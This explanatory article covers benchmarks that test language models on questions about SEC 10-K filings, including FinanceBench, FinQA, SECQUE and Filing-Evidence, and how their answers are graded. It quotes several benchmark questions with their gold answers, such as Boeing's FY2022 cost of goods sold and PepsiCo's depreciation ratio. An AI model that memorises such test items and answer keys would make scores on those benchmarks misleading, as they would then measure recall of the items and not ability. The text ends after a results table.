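# Testing language models on questions about 10-K filings, with and without the filing

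## Annual filings, analysts' questions and where a model's answer comes from

Companies with shares listed in the United States file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Financial analysts use these reports to look up figures, calculate ratios and judge how a business is doing. Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a reference answer, called a gold answer, that a grader uses to mark the model's reply. Some benchmarks supply the filing, while others give the model only the question.

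*FINANCEBENCH*, a 2023 benchmark by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, includes the question "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold (in USD millions)?" Cost of goods sold is what a company spent producing the things it sold, excluding head-office costs, research and interest. The gold answer is $63,078 million.

A model could produce that number from memory if it learned the figure in training. It could also find the number in a document that a user has pasted into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Or a search program could look through a collection of filings and give the model the passages most likely to contain the number. Knowing what a filing looks like helps explain why a wrong answer means something different in each case.

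### What a 10-K contains

SEC rules fix the order of topics, so a reader who knows one 10-K can navigate another. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains them item by item. Item 1 describes the business, including its products, subsidiaries and markets. Item 1A lists the risk factors, generally in order of importance. In Item 7, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), executives explain the year's results and compare them with earlier years. Item 8 contains the audited financial statements. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over the year, the balance sheet shows what the company owned and owed on the last day of the year, and the cash flow statement shows the cash that came in and went out. Item 8 also includes a statement of shareholders' equity, though benchmark questions draw mostly on the other three. The notes that follow explain the accounting and break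 down the totals.

The SEC sets the topics a 10-K must cover and reviews filings, but it does not vouch for their accuracy. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report, and an independent accountant audits the financial statements.

Boeing filed its *Form 10-K For the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2022* (2023) on January 27, 2023. The same 10-K makes up most of Boeing's *2022 Annual Report* for shareholders, which also has photographs and a letter from the chief executive at the front. In the 10-K, the risk factors begin on page 6 and the MD&A on page 20. The financial statements are on pages 53 to 57, and the 22 notes run from page 59 to page 114. Islam and colleagues mention filings of up to 250 pages. So the evidence for a question like the one about Boeing is usually on one or two pages out of a hundred or more, and many of the other pages contain similar-looking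 numbers.

According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026), a model working with such documents needs to find passages in long texts, extract and analyse tables, reason with numbers, and keep track of which period a figure belongs to. The Boeing question requires all of these abilities, even though it looks like a simple look-up.

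### Why one figure has several values

Boeing's income statement has no line for cost of goods sold. It lists cost of products ($53,969 million), cost of services ($9,109 million) and $28 million of interest expense at Boeing Capital, the group's financing arm. These add up to "total costs and expenses" of $63,106 million. The gold answer includes only the product and service lines, but a table in Boeing's MD&A uses "cost of sales" for the whole total, including interest. An analyst who used that table would answer $63,106 million and could reasonably defend it. The difference is 0.04%, which a lenient grader might accept, but other differences in the same filing are larger.

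Some wrong answers come from reading a figure for the wrong period. Boeing's income statement shows three years side by side, and total costs for 2020, $63,843 million, were close enough to the 2022 total that an answer from the wrong column would not look odd. Quarterly results add more columns. Boeing's earnings release for the end of 2023 (Boeing, 2024) puts total costs for the last quarter of 2022, $18,116 million, on the same line as the full-year total.

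Adjustments can matter more. US companies must follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) in their financial statements, but the SEC also lets them present "non-GAAP" measures if they show how these differ from the nearest GAAP figure. Boeing's loss from operations in 2022 was $3,547 million under GAAP. Its "core operating loss", which excludes an adjustment for pension and other retirement costs, was $4,690 million. Both appear in one table in the MD&A, and a careless reader asked for "Boeing's operating loss" could give either number. Boeing also reports two net losses, $5,053 million for the whole group and $4,935 million for the part that belongs to its own shareholders. Cash at the end of the year was $14,614 million on the balance sheet and $14,647 million in the cash flow statement, which includes $33 million of restricted cash.

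A passage may also omit the scale of its figures. On page 70 of the 10-K, Boeing writes that it recorded impairments (write-downs) of "$178" in 2020, meaning $178 million. The instruction to read dollar amounts in millions is at the start of the notes, on page 59. A person reading the filing from the front can easily apply that instruction, but a program given only the paragraph on page 70 does not have it.

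### Fiscal years, revised figures and the public record

"FY2022" is also ambiguous, so anyone comparing it across companies has to check the dates first. A fiscal year is the twelve months, or sometimes the 52 or 53 weeks, that a company's annual accounts cover, and the company chooses when it ends. Boeing's matches the calendar year. Many retailers end theirs around the end of January, after the holiday season, but they don't all name it the same way. Ulta Beauty, a cosmetics chain, uses "fiscal 2022" for the year that ended on January 28, 2023, while Walmart uses "fiscal 2023" for the year that ended three days later.

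A company can also change its figures for a finished year afterwards. Strictly speaking, a restatement is when a company issues new statements to correct an error in ones it has already published. Far more often, a company merely rearranges old figures to match a new layout, as Boeing did with its 2022 figures. By January 2024, it no longer reported Boeing Capital as a separate segment and had moved that business's $28 million of interest from operating costs to the general interest line.

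| Boeing's FY2022 figures, $ million | Boeing, 10-K of January 2023 | Boeing, release of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenues | 66,608 | 66,608 |
| Commercial Airplanes revenues | 25,867 | 26,026 |
| Total costs and expenses | 63,106 | 63,078 |
| Loss from operations | 3,547 | 3,519 |
| Interest and debt expense | 2,533 | 2,561 |
| Net loss | 5,053 | 5,053 |

The 2022 operating loss now has two correct values, depending on the document. The change did not correct a mistake or affect the net loss. The later value, $3,519 million, appears again in Boeing's *2024 Annual Report*. The later total for costs also equals the FinanceBench gold answer exactly. The benchmark came out before that total was published, so an annotator most likely added the product and service lines from the original income statement.

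Companies submit all of these documents through EDGAR (Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval), the SEC's online filing system, which processes about 4,700 filings a day according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. Anyone can read them for free, and the SEC's *Search Filings* page offers keyword search over more than 20 years of text. Users can easily get a 10-K to supply to a model, and developers can easily collect the text for training, so secrecy doesn't explain a model's difficulty with these filings.

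Companies also attach XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) tags to the figures they file. A tag is a label that software can read, linking a number on the page to an accounting item, a period, a unit and a scale. For example, a program can read from the tag on the figure 53,969 that it is a cost for calendar 2022 in millions of US dollars, without using the column headings. Tags remove much of the ambiguity about periods and scale, but less of the ambiguity about names. The standard list of accounting items has separate entries for cost of revenue and for cost of goods and services sold, and companies decide which one fits or define their own items when nothing does. A model that receives only the plain text of a page usually gets no tags.

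### Answering from memory

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. If the finished model produces "63,078" without a document, it does so because training made those digits a likely continuation of the question, not because it can look them up in a stored copy of the Boeing 10-K. Parametric memory is the usual name for what a model can recall this way.

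What a model learns in training is limited by its cutoff, the point after which the training data holds little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in December 2022 cannot have learned the full-year figures in a 10-K that Boeing filed the following month; at best it could extrapolate them from the quarterly reports. Islam and colleagues note that many models' data stops several months or even years before the model's release, and that it is unclear how much financial information the data contains.

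A later training cutoff helps, but it also brings in the revised figures. Training data that runs through 2024 may include both $3,547 million and $3,519 million as Boeing's operating loss for 2022. The revision probably makes the question about cost of goods sold easier, because the 2024 release prints the total, while answering from the original income statement requires recalling two numbers and adding them.

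### Answering from the filing

The simplest alternative is to give the model the document. Putting the whole filing in the prompt, or as much of it as fits, is called long context. The most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, is its context window. Islam and colleagues tested two models this way, with windows of 100,000 and 128,000 tokens. The longest filings did not fit, so the researchers cut them off after roughly the first 100,000 tokens. Later models have much larger windows.

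Retrieval avoids the limit by finding the relevant passages first and putting only those in the prompt. In the usual set-up, a program cuts each filing into chunks, short stretches that it will store and search as units. A second, smaller model turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. A vector store is the database that holds these lists. When a question comes in, the same small model embeds the question, and the store returns the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and the chunk's embedding *c*:

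similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The main model then reads the question and the few chunks with the highest values, and writes its answer.

Because closeness depends on meaning rather than exact wording, a question about "cost of goods sold" can find a table that has only "cost of products". But the search can also confuse one filing with another, because Boeing's income statements for 2021 and 2022 are nearly the same text with different digits, and so are the income statements of many other companies. How much this matters depends on what is in the store. In some of their tests, Islam and colleagues built a separate vector store for each filing, so the search could not return text from another company or year. In others, they used a single store for all 360 documents, which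 they consider closer to how a firm would work. Cutting a filing into chunks can also separate a number from its column heading or from the note that figures are in millions.

### Closed book, open book and the oracle condition

Researchers name these test conditions after school exams. In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question, so it can draw only on parametric memory. In an open-book test, it can also use documents, through long context, a vector store or another kind of search. The oracle condition is an open-book test without the search, in which researchers give the model the exact pages that contain the answer. For the Boeing question, they would provide the income statement, and the model would still have to pick the right column, choose the product and service lines, and add them.

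Islam and colleagues consider both the closed-book and oracle conditions artificial and report them as reference points. In their tests, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, correctly answered 9% of 150 questions in the closed-book condition and 85% in the oracle condition.

A low score without the filing can have several causes. The model's weights may not hold the figures, or the filings may have come out after its training cutoff. The model may also decline to give a figure without a source, even one it might have recalled if pressed, in which case the score partly measures caution. Some of the lost marks may come from ambiguous questions, since a careful reader of Boeing's 10-K could defend two different totals. Financial work with language models may well need retrieval, as many people conclude from such scores, but a closed-book test is an odd way to establish that, since an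 analyst who needed Boeing's costs for 2022 would not answer from memory either.

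## How test questions are written from a 10-K

A closed-book test needs questions that make sense without the filing, and the first large question sets about financial reports mostly lack them. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes the question "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" It names no company, so nobody could answer it from memory. The annotator wrote it while looking at one page of a report, and the model was meant to have that page too.

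### Questions that come with their page

Eleven finance professionals, hired through a freelancing site, wrote the 8,281 questions in FinQA. They worked from single pages of earnings reports by large US companies in the S&P 500 index and wrote up to two questions per page. For each question, they also wrote the calculation as a short program and marked the sentences and table rows it uses. For example, one page shows that a company bought back 619,314 of its own shares in the last quarter of 2012, including 102,400 in December. The question is what percentage of those shares it bought in December, and the program is divide(102400, 619314), which gives 16.5%.

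To keep the pages simple, the researchers allowed at most one table per page and left out tables with nested headings or more than 20 rows. The text and table for each question average 687 tokens, and 59% of the programs have only one step. Even so, the best system they built answered 65% of the test questions correctly, while two outside finance professionals averaged 91% on a sample of 200.

Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) used a similar method in *TAT-QA* to produce 16,552 questions from 182 reports. Each question comes with a table and at least two paragraphs of the text around it. About 30 finance students wrote the questions, and two other people checked each one. The annotators also labelled the scale of any numerical answer that had one. One question about a table of Microsoft's revenue is "How much of the total revenue in 2018 did not come from devices?" The subtraction, 110,360 −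 5,134, gives 105,226, but the answer is correct only with the word "million", which appears in the table's heading rather than beside the numbers.

*ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned FinQA's questions into conversations. Annotators wrote a question for each step of FinQA's multi-step programs, producing 14,115 questions in 3,892 conversations. One conversation starts with the cost of share-based pay in 2010, then covers the related tax benefit, the sum of the two, and "and what was that sum in 2009?" This is closer to how analysts talk, but the model still has the right page throughout.

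A model can therefore do well on all of these sets without being able to find anything in a 10-K. In *DocFinQA*, Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by pairing 7,437 of the FinQA questions with the full filings, which average 123,453 words. They cut each filing into chunks of about 500 tokens and treated the chunk whose wording overlapped most with FinQA's original passage as the right one. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered about 67% of the questions correctly with the original passage, but 41% at best when a search program picked the chunks. The strongest search program had the right chunk among its top three only 55% of the time. Since the questions and the model stayed the same, the drop comes from the search and the irrelevant text it brings in.

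Reddy and colleagues dropped the other 844 FinQA questions, either because they could not get the complete filing or because a model failed to turn the calculation into working code. The code failures could have removed harder questions, though the researchers found that the mix of question wordings changed little.

Other researchers have adapted FinQA in similar ways. *FinGEAR* (2025) matches FinQA questions to 720 full 10-Ks, and *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025) rewrites them for a search across many companies' filings. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) still uses the original version, with all 1,147 test questions and the text and table supplied.

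### Building FinanceBench

FinanceBench questions usually name the company and the year, so researchers can ask the same question closed book, with search, or with the right page provided. Islam and colleagues wrote 10,231 questions about 40 companies, using 360 documents. The 270 10-Ks among them account for 93% of the questions. The other documents are quarterly reports (10-Qs), reports of major events (8-Ks), earnings releases and a few annual reports for shareholders.

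| Question type | Origin | Companies | Full set | Public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-relevant | 25 stock questions, the same for every company | 37 | 925 (9%) | 50 (33%) |
| Novel | Annotators' own questions about a particular report | 37 | 1,323 (13%) | 50 (33%) |
| Metrics-generated | Templates that a program fills with figures from the statements | 32 | 7,983 (78%) | 50 (33%) |

The stock questions are ones an analyst might ask about any company, such as whether it paid a dividend in the last year or whether its operating margin is stable. Some do not fit every business. Gross margin, for instance, means little for a financial services company. In such cases the annotator wrote that the question did not apply and explained why. Annotators were told to write novel questions that were realistic and varied, and that required reasoning as well as look-up. Islam and colleagues later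 found that many of the novel questions in their sample needed only look-up.

For the metrics-generated questions, two annotators copied figures from the income statements, balance sheets and cash flow statements in 10-Ks for 2015 to 2022. They worked from a list of 18 "base metrics", such as total revenue and net income, and recorded a metric only if a single statement gave it clearly. They found about 14 in most filings. A program then combined the base metrics into ratios and put the results into templates. To vary the wording, it chose among 22 openings, 14 endings, two or three names for each statement, and different units.

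This method takes little work, but it makes the gold answers depend on each other. If an annotator misread a company's 2019 revenue, the mistake would affect the answer about revenue and every ratio calculated from it. Leaving out unclear metrics also makes the benchmark less messy than the filings, since an analyst who needs a figure can't skip it just because the company gave it an odd name.

Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with a background in finance, many of them treasury analysts, MBAs or junior analysts. Five left early because of quality problems, and the team discarded their work. Of the other 15, 13 handled the domain-relevant and novel questions and two collected the metrics. A senior analyst checked roughly 10–20% of each annotator's work every week, and the team reviewed about 10% of the domain-relevant and novel questions again at the end. Most gold answers therefore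 rest on one person's reading. Islam and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed, but for FinQA, Chen and colleagues had two more professionals answer 200 questions independently, and the two agreed on 93% of the results.

Each FinanceBench entry includes the gold answer, the evidence text, its page number and the full text of the page. Researchers can therefore run the oracle condition by pasting in the page. Some entries also have a justification that explains the calculation or judgement.

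The researchers sorted the domain-relevant and metrics-generated questions by the kind of reasoning they need. Of these 8,908 questions, 28% need only information extraction (finding a figure or statement), 66% need numerical reasoning and 6% need logical reasoning, such as judging whether a ratio is healthy. The logical reasoning group has 518 questions, exactly 14 times 37, so it almost certainly consists of 14 stock questions repeated for 37 companies. If so, the metrics-generated questions, which make up more than three-quarters of the benchmark, include none that need logical reasoning.

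The benchmark's fiscal-year labels can also differ from a company's own. Islam and colleagues label a fiscal year by the calendar year in which it ends, except for Johnson & Johnson, so Ulta Beauty's "fiscal 2022" becomes FY2023 in their records. If a question uses that label, a model that remembers the figure under Ulta's own label will give the figure for the wrong year.

### From two lines in a filing to a test question

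One metrics-generated question is about PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation in fiscal 2021 as a percentage of revenue. Depreciation and amortisation are the share of the cost of long-lived assets, such as factories and software, that a company records as an expense in a given year. The financial statements in PepsiCo's *2021 Annual Report* include both this expense and revenue.

The income statement, on page 59, shows net revenue of $79,474 million for the year that ended on December 25, 2021. The cash flow statement, on page 61, shows depreciation and amortisation of $2,710 million. The program only has to divide one by the other:

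2,710 / 79,474 = 0.0341, or 3.4%

It then adds an opening, in this case a request for help calculating a financial metric from the two statements. The finished entry contains the question, the percentage, and the text of both pages as evidence.

The question also specifies depreciation and amortisation "as shown in cash flow statement", which matters because the filing contains other amortisation figures. The next line of the same statement lists $505 million for the amortisation of leased assets, and including it would raise the answer to 4.0%. A note on page 75 gives $91 million for the amortisation of intangible assets such as brands. If a search program returned this note instead of the cash flow statement, the model would have a real PepsiCo figure that does not answer the question. Taking both numbers in the calculation from the 2020 column would give 3.6%.

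So the template removes an ambiguity, but it also indicates where to look, which a colleague's question often would not. Some templates end with a sentence such as "Please utilize information provided primarily within the income statement". In a closed-book test there is no income statement, so a cautious model could reasonably reply that it cannot see the document. This probably lowers closed-book scores somewhat, regardless of what the model remembers.

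### The 150-question sample

Islam and colleagues graded answers by hand, so they tested models on 150 questions instead of all 10,231. They took two examples of each standard question and randomly chose 50 novel and 50 metrics-generated questions. They published this sample, with the answers, in November 2023.

Equal numbers make it easier to compare the three types, but they change what the overall score means. If *d*, *n* and *m* are a model's accuracy on domain-relevant, novel and metrics-generated questions, then:

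score on the sample = (*d* + *n* + *m*) / 3

expected score on the full set = 0.09*d* + 0.13*n* + 0.78*m*

A model's scores on the sample and the full set differ whenever it finds the metrics-generated questions easier or harder than the rest. Islam and colleagues report that models usually did worst on these questions, so scores are usually higher on the sample than they would be on the full set. In the closed-book condition, GPT-4-Turbo answered 14 of the 150 sample questions correctly. If metrics-generated questions were its weakest type there too, its expected score on the full set would be between 2.5% (if all 14 correct answers were on stock questions) and 9% (if they were spread evenly across the question types).

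With the whole filing in the prompt, however, GPT-4-Turbo did best on the metrics-generated questions, so its 79% score in that condition would be higher on the full set. The gap between its scores from memory and from the filing would probably also be larger than in the sample.

The full set's weights may still be wrong. Metrics-generated questions make up 78% of it because a program can write thousands of them, and nobody has shown that analysts spend 78% of their time on such questions. Scores for each type would be more informative than either average, although 50 questions is a small sample. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

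Islam and colleagues also list limitations of the benchmark itself. Every question stands alone, whereas analysts ask follow-ups. The documents are all public, which favours large companies with well-audited, well-written reports. No question compares two companies, partly because the analysts interviewed said they mostly ask about one at a time. Some gold answers are open to dispute, and some questions are simple enough for most models to answer, often without a document. GPT-4-Turbo's 14 correct answers suggest that few questions are this simple, at least among those it attempted.

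*FinSAgent* (2026) describes the public version of FinanceBench as the single-filing benchmark most favourable to long context, because the evidence for a question is usually in one annual report.

### What later benchmarks changed

In *SECQUE*, Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues (2025) set out to add harder questions and comparisons between companies. Three financial experts wrote 565 questions from 45 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and two more helped review them. The set has 220 questions on comparisons and trends, 188 on ratios, 85 on risk factors and 72 that call for an analyst's insight. One ratio question is "How has NVIDIA's Interest Coverage Ratio changed from 2023 to 2024?" Answering it requires knowing that this ratio is operating profit divided by interest expense. NVIDIA's rose from 4,224 / 262 = 16.1 to 32,972 / 257 = 128.3.

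FinanceBench's templates often supply such formulas. A question about Activision Blizzard, for instance, defines fixed asset turnover as revenue divided by the average of two years' property, plant and equipment. SECQUE therefore tests more financial knowledge, but it does not test search, because experts selected the relevant pages, five per question on average, and the model receives them with the question. SECQUE scores are comparable with FinanceBench scores from the oracle condition, but not with those from the vector stores.

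*FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025) focuses on the conventions and assumptions of investment work. Its annotators had worked at hedge funds, private equity firms or investment banks. Some questions require recalculating figures from a 10-K according to professional practice. For example, an analyst working out how many days a company takes to pay its suppliers should use the average amount it owed them over the year, not the amount on the last day.

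Other FinanceQA questions have no complete answer in the filing. Costco reports its variable lease costs but not the value of the assets behind them. The expected solution is to assume that the assets stand in the same proportion as the costs:

variable lease assets = operating lease assets × (variable lease costs / operating lease costs)

None of the four models that Mateega and colleagues tested, which included OpenAI's o1, got more than 5% of these assumption-based questions right. Those models are now old, and answers had to match exactly, even though another analyst might defend a different assumption. FinanceQA also has conceptual questions that need no filing. For example, if a company is worth twice its sales and five times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), then EBITDA must be 2/5, or 40%, of sales. The o1 model scored 86% on these conceptual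 questions, which shows that a model can do well without documents when the question contains all the necessary numbers.

Benchmark questions can also involve more filings than they used to. *Fin-RATE* (2026) has 7,500 questions on 2,472 filings, including comparisons across companies and years.

At that scale, writing every answer by hand is expensive. One alternative is to take the answers from the companies' XBRL tags. This would work well for the PepsiCo question, which needs two clearly labelled lines. Boeing's cost of goods sold is harder, because a program would have to know which two lines to add. Tags also don't help with questions about why a margin fell or how serious a risk is.

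### Are the questions realistic?

Islam and colleagues describe the FinanceBench questions as "ecologically valid", meaning that they resemble what analysts ask at work. Mateega and colleagues argue that the benchmark mostly tests basic extraction, and cite a question about how much the manufacturer 3M spent on capital projects in 2018, which a simple text search could answer. But by Islam and colleagues' count, only 28% of the questions they classified are pure extraction. The criticism is fairer as a point about difficulty, since much of the numerical reasoning consists of dividing one labelled figure by another.

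Mateega and colleagues also object to benchmarks such as FinQA in which annotators read a document and then think of a question, because analysts start with a question and then look for evidence. This objection mostly doesn't apply to FinanceBench's 25 standard questions, since the team asked the same ones about every company. It partly applies to FinanceQA, whose annotators also had a company's filing to hand when they wrote their questions.

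The stock questions have a different problem, which "Is 3M a capital-intensive business based on FY2022 data?" illustrates well. A capital-intensive business needs a lot of plant and equipment to produce its sales. This is certainly something an analyst would want to know. The gold answer is no, and it gives three ratios:

- Capital spending was 5.1% of revenue ($1,749 million out of $34,229 million).
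- Fixed assets were 20% of total assets ($9,178 million out of $46,455 million).
- Return on assets, or profit divided by total assets, was 12.4%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is debatable. There is no agreed level at which a company becomes capital-intensive, so the ratios can't settle whether PepsiCo, with slightly higher figures of 5.8% and 24% in 2021, would qualify. The 20% also depends on which assets are counted. Goodwill and other intangible assets make up more than a third of 3M's total, and excluding them raises the share of fixed assets to 32%. Return on assets mainly measures profitability, and 3M's profit that year included a $2,724 million gain from divesting businesses as well as large one-off charges.

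*FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a newer benchmark in English and Chinese, explicitly requires this kind of background knowledge. Its questions combine evidence in the documents with "implicit context", such as knowing how to interpret a margin. "Implicit context" describes the 3M question more accurately than "logical reasoning" does, because the difficulty is in choosing the standard of comparison.

Islam and colleagues recognise that questions about capital intensity are ambiguous, and accepted answers that differed from the gold answer if the reasoning was valid. This is fair to the models, but it makes the question a poor test of whether a model has read the filing. A model without the filing could answer that 3M is a diversified manufacturer with moderate capital needs, and a grader might well accept it. The PepsiCo question sounds less like one an analyst would ask, but a model is very unlikely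 to arrive at 3.4% without finding or remembering the two figures.

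## How answers are graded

A model asked for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation as a share of revenue might reply 3.4%, 3.41%, 0.034 or "roughly 3%", or say that it cannot see the filing. The grader needs a rule for each of these replies, and the choice of rules can change a score considerably.

### FinanceBench's three labels

Islam and colleagues sorted replies by hand into three groups: correct, incorrect and failed to answer. One member of the research team labelled each reply, and the team discussed difficult cases and spot-checked replies from every model. They allowed very small rounding errors, and they let a model answer in billions when the question asked for millions. A right answer still counted as incorrect if the model's logic or arithmetic plainly contradicted the evidence behind the gold answer.

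Islam and colleagues also accepted "different but valid" answers, as on the capital-intensity question, so some labels depend on what one grader finds convincing. They don't report how often two graders would have agreed.

A reply counted as a failure to answer if the model said it lacked the necessary information. Some of these replies explained where to find the figure, which an analyst might well find useful, but they received no credit.

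### Wrong figures and refusals

Accuracy alone hides the difference between the last two labels. When all the filings shared one vector store, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama2, an open model from Meta, each answered 29 of the 150 questions correctly. Llama2 got 104 wrong and declined 17, while GPT-4-Turbo got 20 wrong and declined 101. Attempted accuracy separates them by leaving out the refusals:

attempted accuracy = correct / (correct + incorrect)

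This gives 29/133, or 22%, for Llama2 and 29/49, or 59%, for GPT-4-Turbo.

If a model refuses to answer, an analyst has to look up the figure. A wrong figure creates the same work if the analyst notices the error, but could do much more harm if it ends up in a valuation. Suppose a wrong figure carries a penalty of *w* and a refusal a penalty of *r*. Llama2's total penalty is then 104*w* + 17*r* and GPT-4-Turbo's is 20*w* + 101*r*, so Llama2's is higher by 84(*w* − *r*). GPT-4-Turbo is therefore the better tool whenever a wrong figure does more harm than a refusal, even though the two models have the same accuracy.

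GPT-4-Turbo got 20 of its 49 answers wrong, so an analyst would have to check every figure it produced, which would take away most of the time saved. Refusals probably matter more for better models, because their users are tempted to stop checking. Accuracy on attempted questions should be reported with the share of questions attempted, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest scores 100%.

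### Matching numbers

When the gold answer is a number, a program can do the grading. It accepts a reply if

|answer − gold answer| / |gold answer| ≤ tolerance

Checking whether a number is within a set tolerance of the answer key costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but somebody has to choose the tolerance. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.2% and reports that an earlier set of financial tests allowed 1%. Boeing's two values for its 2022 operating loss, $3,547 million and $3,519 million, are 0.8% apart. A model that gave one when the key had the other would pass at 1% and fail at 0.2%.

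A strict tolerance can also reject the more precise answer. PepsiCo's ratio is 3.41% to two decimal places, which is 0.3% away from a gold answer of 3.4%. The gap can be larger for small numbers. One FinanceBench question asks for the 2022 return on assets of AES, an electricity company, rounded to two decimal places, and the gold answer is −0.02. Any value between −1.5% and −2.5% rounds to −0.02. If the exact value were −1.6%, a model that gave it would be 20% away from the gold answer.

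If grading allows no tolerance, trivial differences count as errors. *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, by the financial data company Daloopa, lists 1,459 million as a rounding error where the expected answer was 1,458.7 million. The best remedy is to specify the unit and number of decimal places in the question, as Tang and colleagues do, and round before comparing, though numeric matching still can't grade an explanation.

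### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a second language model as a judge, which reads the question, the gold answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade replies to 500 questions about single financial figures. They instructed it to treat "$1.5 billion" and "1,500 million" as equal, and to read parentheses or a word such as "loss" as possible signs of a negative number.

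To check the judge, Kim and Huang reviewed all 524 replies it had marked wrong in the eight set-ups where models could query a financial database. They found and corrected 13 mistakes (2.5%). These corrections could only raise scores, because Kim and Huang did not check the roughly 3,500 replies the judge had marked right. Any wrong answers among those still count as correct.

Ben Yoash and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade replies for SECQUE. It scores each reply five times as 0 (incorrect), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct), and the sum decides the final grade: at least 6 is correct, 4 or 5 is partly correct, and anything lower is incorrect. Finance experts then graded 124 of the same replies. They agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's "correct" grades and 75% of its grades overall.

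The researchers picked questions on which automated judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary questions should be higher. But they also chose the cut-offs of 6 and 4 to fit these same 124 replies, which inflates the measured agreement. When they used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, agreement fell to about 52%, and it recognised fewer than half of the answers that the experts considered fully correct.

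People can also check a model's grades. *AgenticRAG* (2026) used a model to grade FinanceBench answers and then reviewed the results by hand.

### Rubrics that award points for steps

Longer research questions rarely have a single number as their answer, so some benchmarks use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BigFinanceBench*, give every criterion a weight from 1 to 10. The score is

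Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Two model judges apply the criteria to the model's searches and calculations as well as to its final answer.

One question asks how much the yearly subscription revenue of the business arm of Udemy, which sells online courses, would grow if existing customers' spending fell to 97% of its current level and new customers added $25 million. Revenue is currently $527.20 million, so it would become 527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = $536.38 million, an increase of 1.74%. The nine grading criteria add up to 30 points (the paper gives the total as 32), and the final percentage is worth 10 of them. A model that makes a mistake only in the last division still earns 20 points, while right-or-wrong grading would give it none.

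Partial credit is less fair when the steps depend on each other. A model that misread the 97% as 95% and did everything else correctly would lose 24 of the 30 points. These are the points for that rate, three intermediate amounts and the final answer. Rubrics also favour answers that use their author's method. Wang and colleagues try to limit this by including only steps that reviewers considered necessary for a perfect answer.

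*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) has 11,543 criteria for grading answers to 220 questions. Three model judges vote on each criterion, and the majority decides.

### Requiring evidence

A model can also produce the right number from the wrong passage, as Mansouri, Saad and colleagues warn in *FinRank* (2026). In *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of models that search for financial information, 17% of correct answers lacked a complete chain of evidence. The best model's pass rate was 88% under the looser of two grading rules and 69% under the stricter one.

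One safeguard is to make the model cite a source and have a program check the answer against it. How well this works depends on how precisely the model must cite. *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), by the small consultancy Tesseract Academy, tested a simple check on the published FinanceBench replies. The check flags an answer if its figure does not appear in the source. It caught 57% of the wrong answers when the source was the page that FinanceBench's annotators had cited, but only 4% when the source was the whole filing, because a typical filing contains about 1,270 different numbers and almost any figure appears somewhere in it.

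Even with the right page, more than half of the flagged answers were correct. They were often flagged because the model had calculated a ratio that does not appear in any filing. A working system would also lack the annotators' choice of page, so it would have to use whatever passage its search returned.

#### Filing-Evidence

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) introduces Filing-Evidence, a larger test of this idea with 1,000 questions on 90 filings. The filings are the latest 10-K and quarterly 10-Q from each of 45 large US companies, and the gold answers come from the companies' XBRL tags. With each question, the model gets three pages in random order, usually the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. For 125 of the questions, none of the pages contains the figure, and the correct reply is "not found".

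Otherwise, the model has to give a value, its scale, a page number and a quotation. A program checks that it can read the reply, that the model received the cited page, that the quotation appears word for word on that page, and that the quotation contains the value. The gold answer is used only after these checks, for scoring.

Nandula tested ten models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the plain set-up, each model answered once. In the retry set-up, a model whose reply failed a check was told which check it had failed and tried again. Five of the ten also had a reasoning mode, in which they could work through the problem at length before answering. The table shows accuracy on the 875 answerable questions. The number after the slash is how many of all 1,000 replies gave a wrong value for an answerable question but still passed every check.

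| Model | Plain | With retry | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% / 36 | 84.5% / 36 | 74.6% / 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% / 112 | 77.4% / 118 | 80.7% / 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% / 64 | 76.2% / 72 | 81.3% / 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% / 110 | 73.0% / 111 | 82.3% / 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% / 77 | 69.6% / 86 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% / 117 | 64.3% / 134 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% / 102 | 62.7% / 124 | – |
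| Phi-4 | 57.3% / 151 | 60.8% / 167 | – |
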